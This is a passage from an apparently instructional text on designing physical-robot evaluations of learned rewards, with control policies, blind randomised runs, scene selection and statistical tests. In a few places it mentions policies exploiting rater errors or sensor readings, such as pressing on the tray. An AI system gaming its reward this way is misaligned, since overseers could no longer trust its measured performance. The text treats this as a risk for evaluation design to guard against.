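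The ratings have to stay out of training, or the policy will start to exploit the rater's errors too. The rater should not see the reward model's scores, and should view the scene from a different angle than the model's camera. From the same angle, an illusion like the 2017 grasping hand could lead both to score a failure as a success, and rated success would rise along with the learned reward. The rater should also note which object the robot moved and what went wrong in each failure, because an unwanted behavior can become more common while the success rate improves, as in the drawer experiments.

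## Designing an evaluation on a physical robot

To test whether a learned reward is good, a laboratory has to compare several policies under the same conditions and decide most of the details before running the robot. This section follows one task from start to finish to show what those details are.

Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table by putting a mug, a plate, a fork and a carton in a tray. A laptop sits near one edge of the table. The user wants the arm to keep the mug upright, because it may hold coffee, and to stay away from the laptop. The experimenters learn a reward from the user's comparisons of recorded runs and freeze it. They want to know whether a new policy trained on this reward will clear tables the way the user wants, including tables that look different from those in the recordings.

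### A success rule and four policies

Without a written success rule, evaluators can disagree about the same run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the rule before the test and that someone else apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice what the rule leaves out.

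For the table, the rule could be that all four items are in the tray when the arm stops and stay there for five seconds. This rule leaves out the mug's angle and the distance to the laptop, which the user will judge separately.

The experimenters then prepare four policies, all starting from the same pretrained policy. They train three of these further, with the same optimiser and for the same number of attempts.

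| Policy | Further training | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|---|
| S (starting) | None | Crediting the reward with skills the robot already had |
| H (human) | A person scores every attempt | Blaming the reward for the limits of the optimiser or the robot |
| A | The frozen learned reward | Crediting the final reward with the work of its earlier versions |
| B | A second learned reward, also frozen | Crediting reward A with what another reward would achieve too |

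If a policy was trained while reward A was still changing, the experimenters keep it as a fifth condition. If policy A performs much worse than this policy, the final reward alone is not enough to train an equally good policy.

Lee and colleagues used most of this design on their WidowX arm. They compared three rewards, using the same starting policy, the same optimiser and 6,000 training steps for each. However, the person and the reward models scored attempts on different scales, so the form of the reward changed along with its source. In the table-clearing evaluation, the person should use the same scale as the learned rewards. That person should also be the user, or at least know what the user wants. Otherwise, policy H will learn someone else's standard for a cleared table.

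### Scenes chosen in advance

The experimenters choose 20 scenes before they run any policy, so they can't drop the awkward ones later. Four repeat the training layout. The other 16 each change one thing: four move the items, four put the laptop closer to the tray, four use a different mug and carton, and four move the camera. The four scenes with the laptop closer to the tray are the most useful for testing the weights, because the shortest path to the tray passes over the laptop, which the user wants to protect.

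Small differences between scenes can matter more than differences between policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies on five starting arrangements, with overall success rates of 72 and 80 percent. Both policies always succeeded in three of the arrangements and mostly failed in another. If one policy had by chance been tested more often on the easy arrangements, it would have looked much better. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, switching which side the camera and a container were on changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

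To match the scenes, the operator can lay a photograph of the intended arrangement over the live camera image and move the objects until the two line up. The overlay also helps detect unintended changes. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs on four arrangements, but after someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs on the same arrangements. If the success rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 400 times.

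Testing a policy in four scenes with one new mug shows how it handles that mug, not new mugs in general. For a claim about new objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 20 objects with five trials each for a preliminary test, and 93 objects to estimate the success rate to within about 10 percentage points.

### Blind runs in a mixed order

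The experimenters should set up one scene, run all four policies on it in random order, and restore the scene after each run. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) and *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) both use this method, which spreads slow changes roughly evenly over the policies. If the experimenters instead ran policy H in the morning and policy A in the afternoon, a change in the light or a worn gripper could look like an effect of the reward. A computer picks the order and hides the policy's name, so the operator can't reset the table more carefully for a favourite.

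The people who rate the runs shouldn't know which policy produced each one either, as in RoboArena's double-blind comparisons. This takes some planning when the raters have taught the robot themselves, as in the Fetch study. Right after the teaching ends, experimenters can ask the raters how easy it was, and later show them the runs labeled only with code letters.

Order can also affect ratings. Someone who has just seen the arm knock over a mug may be generous to the next policy. Counterbalancing spreads this effect by giving different raters different orders:

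- S, H, B, A
- H, A, S, B
- A, B, H, S
- B, S, A, H

Across these four orders, each policy takes every position once and directly follows every other policy once. The number of raters should therefore be a multiple of four.

### Two questions and a sensor record

After each run, the user answers two questions. The first, "Did the robot clear the table?", is a yes or no question that any careful observer could answer using the written rule. The second, "Did it clear the table the way I wanted?", is one only the user can answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. If all four items are in the tray but the mug lies on its side in a puddle of coffee, the user could answer "yes" and 2.

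The operator also records milestones, such as whether the arm picked up each item or dropped one. People make mistakes in these records as well. In *A Careful Examination*, separate reviewers checked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 rollouts. They disagreed with 2.31 percent of the original success labels and 6.25 percent of all the answers. Checking the table data in a similar way would take an hour or two of watching videos.

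Sensors can record what people overlook. A scale under the tray shows whether all four items arrived, a force sensor in the wrist registers bumps, and the joint angles give the gripper's distance to the laptop. Kress-Gazit and colleagues turned such readings into an automatic check for a robot that pushes a bowl without touching the table. The check requires the gripper's recorded height to be above 0.25 whenever the contact reading is above 100. A run in which the robot never touches the bowl also passes, just as an arm that never moves stays clear of the laptop, so these checks can't replace the success rule.

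Like the ratings, these measurements have to stay out of training. If policy A were trained to keep the scale's reading high, it might learn to press on the tray. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives the same advice for measures of contact quality.

The policy with the highest success rate is often not the best on other measures. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) measured collisions, slips, jerky movement, path length and progress on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The most successful policy was also the best on these other measures in only 34 of 104 comparisons.

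### What 20 trials can show

The Wilson interval gives a range of long-run success rates compatible with the observed count. If p̂ is the share of successes in n trials, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 10 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 30 to 70 percent. Unlike simpler formulas, it still gives a sensible range after 0 or 20 successes.

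Fisher's exact test compares two policies by assuming that they are equally good and calculating the probability, called the p-value, that chance would divide the successes at least as unevenly as in the data. The table shows the results of this test for the counts from Lee and colleagues' robot trials.

| Task | Rewards compared | Successes out of 20 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the monkey | Human and RoboReward | 15 and 10 | 0.19 |
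| Moving the monkey | RoboReward and Gemini | 10 and 2 | 0.014 |
| Opening the drawer | Human and RoboReward | 18 and 16 | 0.66 |
| Opening the drawer | RoboReward and Gemini | 16 and 9 | 0.048 |

The trials are good evidence that the policy trained with RoboReward moved the monkey better than the one trained with Gemini. They don't establish that human rewards led to a better policy than RoboReward, or that the two are equally good.

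Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Three rewards make three pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.017. The monkey result for RoboReward and Gemini still passes, but the drawer result doesn't. Four policies make six pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.008. The experimenters can avoid most of this loss of statistical power by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as A against H.

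*A Careful Examination* warns against comparing intervals by eye instead of running a test. The interval for 10 successes in 20 trials is 29.9 to 70.1 percent, and the interval for 2 successes in 20 is 2.8 to 30.1 percent. They overlap slightly, although the p-value for the difference is 0.014.

Running both policies on the same scenes allows a more sensitive test, such as McNemar's, which uses only the scenes in which exactly one policy succeeds. Suppose H succeeds in 15 of 20 scenes and A in 10. If H succeeds everywhere A does and in five more scenes, the exact p-value is 0.06. If H alone succeeds in eight scenes and A alone in three, the p-value is 0.23. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a report should also give the number of scenes in which only one policy succeeded.

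Several sources calculate how many trials a study needs. Each comparison in the table has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Aim | Trials needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one success rate to within about 10 points | 100 | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
| Detect a 20-point difference on matched scenes | 57 pairs | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
| Distinguish 60 from 70 percent without matching | 356 per policy | Gao and colleagues |
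| Detect a 5-point difference on matched scenes | 600 to 1,500 pairs | Arkhangelskiy |

The figure of 57 pairs fits a case in which one policy succeeds and the other fails in about 30 percent of the scenes. If that happens in half the scenes, the usual formula gives 96 pairs. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 runs per task to distinguish policies whose success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points, and notes that 10 runs leave a margin of about 30 points either way when the success rate is near 50 percent.

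### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If experimenters run 20 trials, find a p-value of 0.08 and then add 10 more, an ordinary test is more likely to give a false result, because each extra check is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets experimenters check the result after every trial. Experimenters choose the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of a false result in advance. STEP spreads that risk evenly, so a risk of 5 percent over at most 50 trials per policy leaves 0.1 percentage points for each step. A program then calculates which counts of successes justify stopping at each step.

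In a towel-folding task, one version of a policy succeeded in 56 percent of 50 trials and another in 92 percent of 50. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials per version. Closer results require far more trials. When two sets of conditions gave 59 and 68 percent on another task, 100 trials each were not enough for a decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that it would take about 500 if those were the true rates.

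Progress scores can shorten the test further. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of runs:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' progress scores, from 0 to 1. The method sets ξ, also between 0 and 1, from the earlier runs. At a 5 percent risk, the experimenters stop when the evidence reaches 20. If one policy is always ahead by 0.4 and ξ stays at 0.5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.2 with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

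On a counter-clearing task, this method needed 16 trials per policy, while STEP needed 23 with success labels. However, the first result supports a claim about average progress, and the second a claim about success rate. In an apple-cutting task, progress scores separated two policies after 29 trials each, but success labels had not separated them after 50. One policy made more progress on average, but there was no clear evidence that it finished the task more often.

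Both methods require independent trials. Each run at the table involves four items, but the 80 results from 20 runs aren't independent, because a toppled mug can block the way to the fork. If the outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 results carry about as much information as 80/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 32 independent ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots work through a series of jobs without a reset, recommends using the whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence statistically. Arkhangelskiy resamples whole runs for the same reason.

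### Why one trained policy is not enough

Even 1,000 trials of policy A would measure only policy A. Training depends partly on chance, such as which movements the robot tries early on, so the same reward can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another. Experimenters therefore have to repeat the training to evaluate the reward.

Suppose the success rates of policies trained on reward A typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points. With m training runs and k trials of each policy, the standard error of the estimated average is

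√(0.15²/m + v/(mk))

where v is the variance of a single trial, about 0.22 if the average success rate is 60 percent. One policy with 100 trials gives a standard error of 16 points. Five policies with 20 trials each give 8 points for the same number of trials. Unlimited trials of one policy would still leave 15 points.

A small number of training runs also limits which statistical tests can work. With three policies trained on each of two rewards, a two-sided rank test on their success rates cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every policy from one reward beats every policy from the other. With four policies per reward, the minimum is 0.03. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* advises reporting three training runs as a range instead of a confidence interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which language models set up the training of robot policies, repeats generation and training ten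 times per task and counts each repetition as one trial.

All of this concerns one learned reward. To make a claim about the learning method, the experimenters would also have to collect new feedback and learn the reward again, preferably with several users.

### From pattern to cause

The experimenters now have ratings, sensor records and learned rewards for the same runs. A learned reward has no natural scale, so the experimenters first use it to score a good demonstration and an obvious failure in each scene. They then count a run's reward as high if it is close to the demonstration's score and low if it is close to the failure's.

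| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, low learned reward | The reward fails to recognise good behaviour, or the raters missed a fault | Check the sensor record; if it is clean, repeat the run with the camera in its original position |
| Low rating, high learned reward | The policy exploits an error, or the reward leaves out something the user values | Watch the disliked runs with the highest rewards, and see which of the two questions got the low answer |
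| Low rating, low learned reward | The optimiser has not found the behaviour that the reward favours | Train longer, and check whether policy H also fails |
| Good in the training scenes, poor in the test scenes | The reward overfits, or the policy can't handle the new scene | Train new policies in the test scene, on the frozen reward and on human rewards |
| Original policy good, fresh policy poor | The final reward gives poor guidance to a beginner | Score clumsy early runs and compare their order with a person's ranking |
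| Table cleared, but not as the user wanted | The reward describes the task but not the preference | Ask the user to compare successful runs |
| High rating, poor sensor record | The fault is hard to see | Show the raters another camera view and ask again |

Suppose policy A clears the table in the training layout but leaves the mug behind when the laptop is closer. The experimenters train two new policies in the changed scene, one on reward A and one on human scores. If only the second learns to move the mug, the learned reward is probably the problem. If both learn it, the reward works in that scene, and the earlier policy had not learned to handle the new layout. If both fail, the optimiser may need more attempts, or the arm may be unable to reach the mug safely.

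The table gives likely causes, and a run can have more than one. Descriptions of the failures help to tell these causes apart. In an example report by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 runs and another did so in 14, which is no meaningful difference. The first usually failed because it missed or dropped the bar. The second picked it up every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Both policies had learned by copying demonstrations. If they had been trained with learned rewards, the first pattern would suggest a problem with control, and the second a possible error in how the reward represents the goal.

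Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend reporting the success rule, the number of runs, the starting arrangements, the timing of the sessions and the common failures. Researchers testing a reward should also report how many times they trained each policy and include the learned reward for every run, so that others can look for the patterns in the table.

### Cost and safety

Running four policies once in each of 20 scenes takes 80 rollouts, or about five and a half hours at the rate Sandhu and colleagues measured. Training takes longer. Lee and colleagues trained each policy for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, which requires at least 86 attempts. At the same rate, that would take nearly six hours per policy, or about 87 hours for five policies on each of three rewards.

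The full protocol in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* needs 942 rollouts to compare two policies on three tasks, mostly because of the trials with new objects. The survey estimates that this would take 16 hours at one minute per rollout, but at Sandhu and colleagues' rate it would take about 64 hours. The survey did not run the protocol itself.

The operator must be able to stop the robot at any time without knowing which policy is running. In Arkhangelskiy's study, the operator could intervene only with a safety stop, which counted as a failure for the item the robot was handling. Across the four policies, 2.0 to 18.6 percent of runs ended this way. Leaving those runs out would have hidden much of what was wrong with the worst policy.

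All the policies should have the same limits on speed and force. Using a plastic mug and a broken laptop reduces the damage from accidents, but both should look like the objects they replace because the reward may depend on their appearance. The experimenters should also log every time a limit takes effect, because raters won't see the error if the controller stops the arm just before it hits the laptop.

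### What a small laboratory should do first

A group with one robot can put the cheapest tests first and stop when it finds a serious error.

1. Write the success rule and the two questions, choose the 20 scenes, and run the starting policy once in each. This takes less than an hour and a half. If the policy nearly always succeeds, the scenes are too easy to show what the reward adds.
2. Ask the user to rank these recordings along with a few good demonstrations, then compare the ranking with the learned reward's order. If the reward puts failures above successes, repair it before training anything.
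3. If a simulator is available, train at least four new policies on the frozen reward and four on the simulator's own success signal. Test them in the changed scenes, where a collision costs nothing.
4. On the robot, train one policy on the learned reward and one on human scores. Run both blind in the 20 scenes, and have the user answer the two questions.

The last step takes 40 test rollouts and at least 172 training attempts, or about 14 hours in total. Twenty matched pairs will usually reveal a gap of about 40 percentage points but will often miss a gap of 20 points. If the gap is smaller, the group can report the counts without drawing a conclusion. It can also add scenes if it planned from the start to use a test that allows this.
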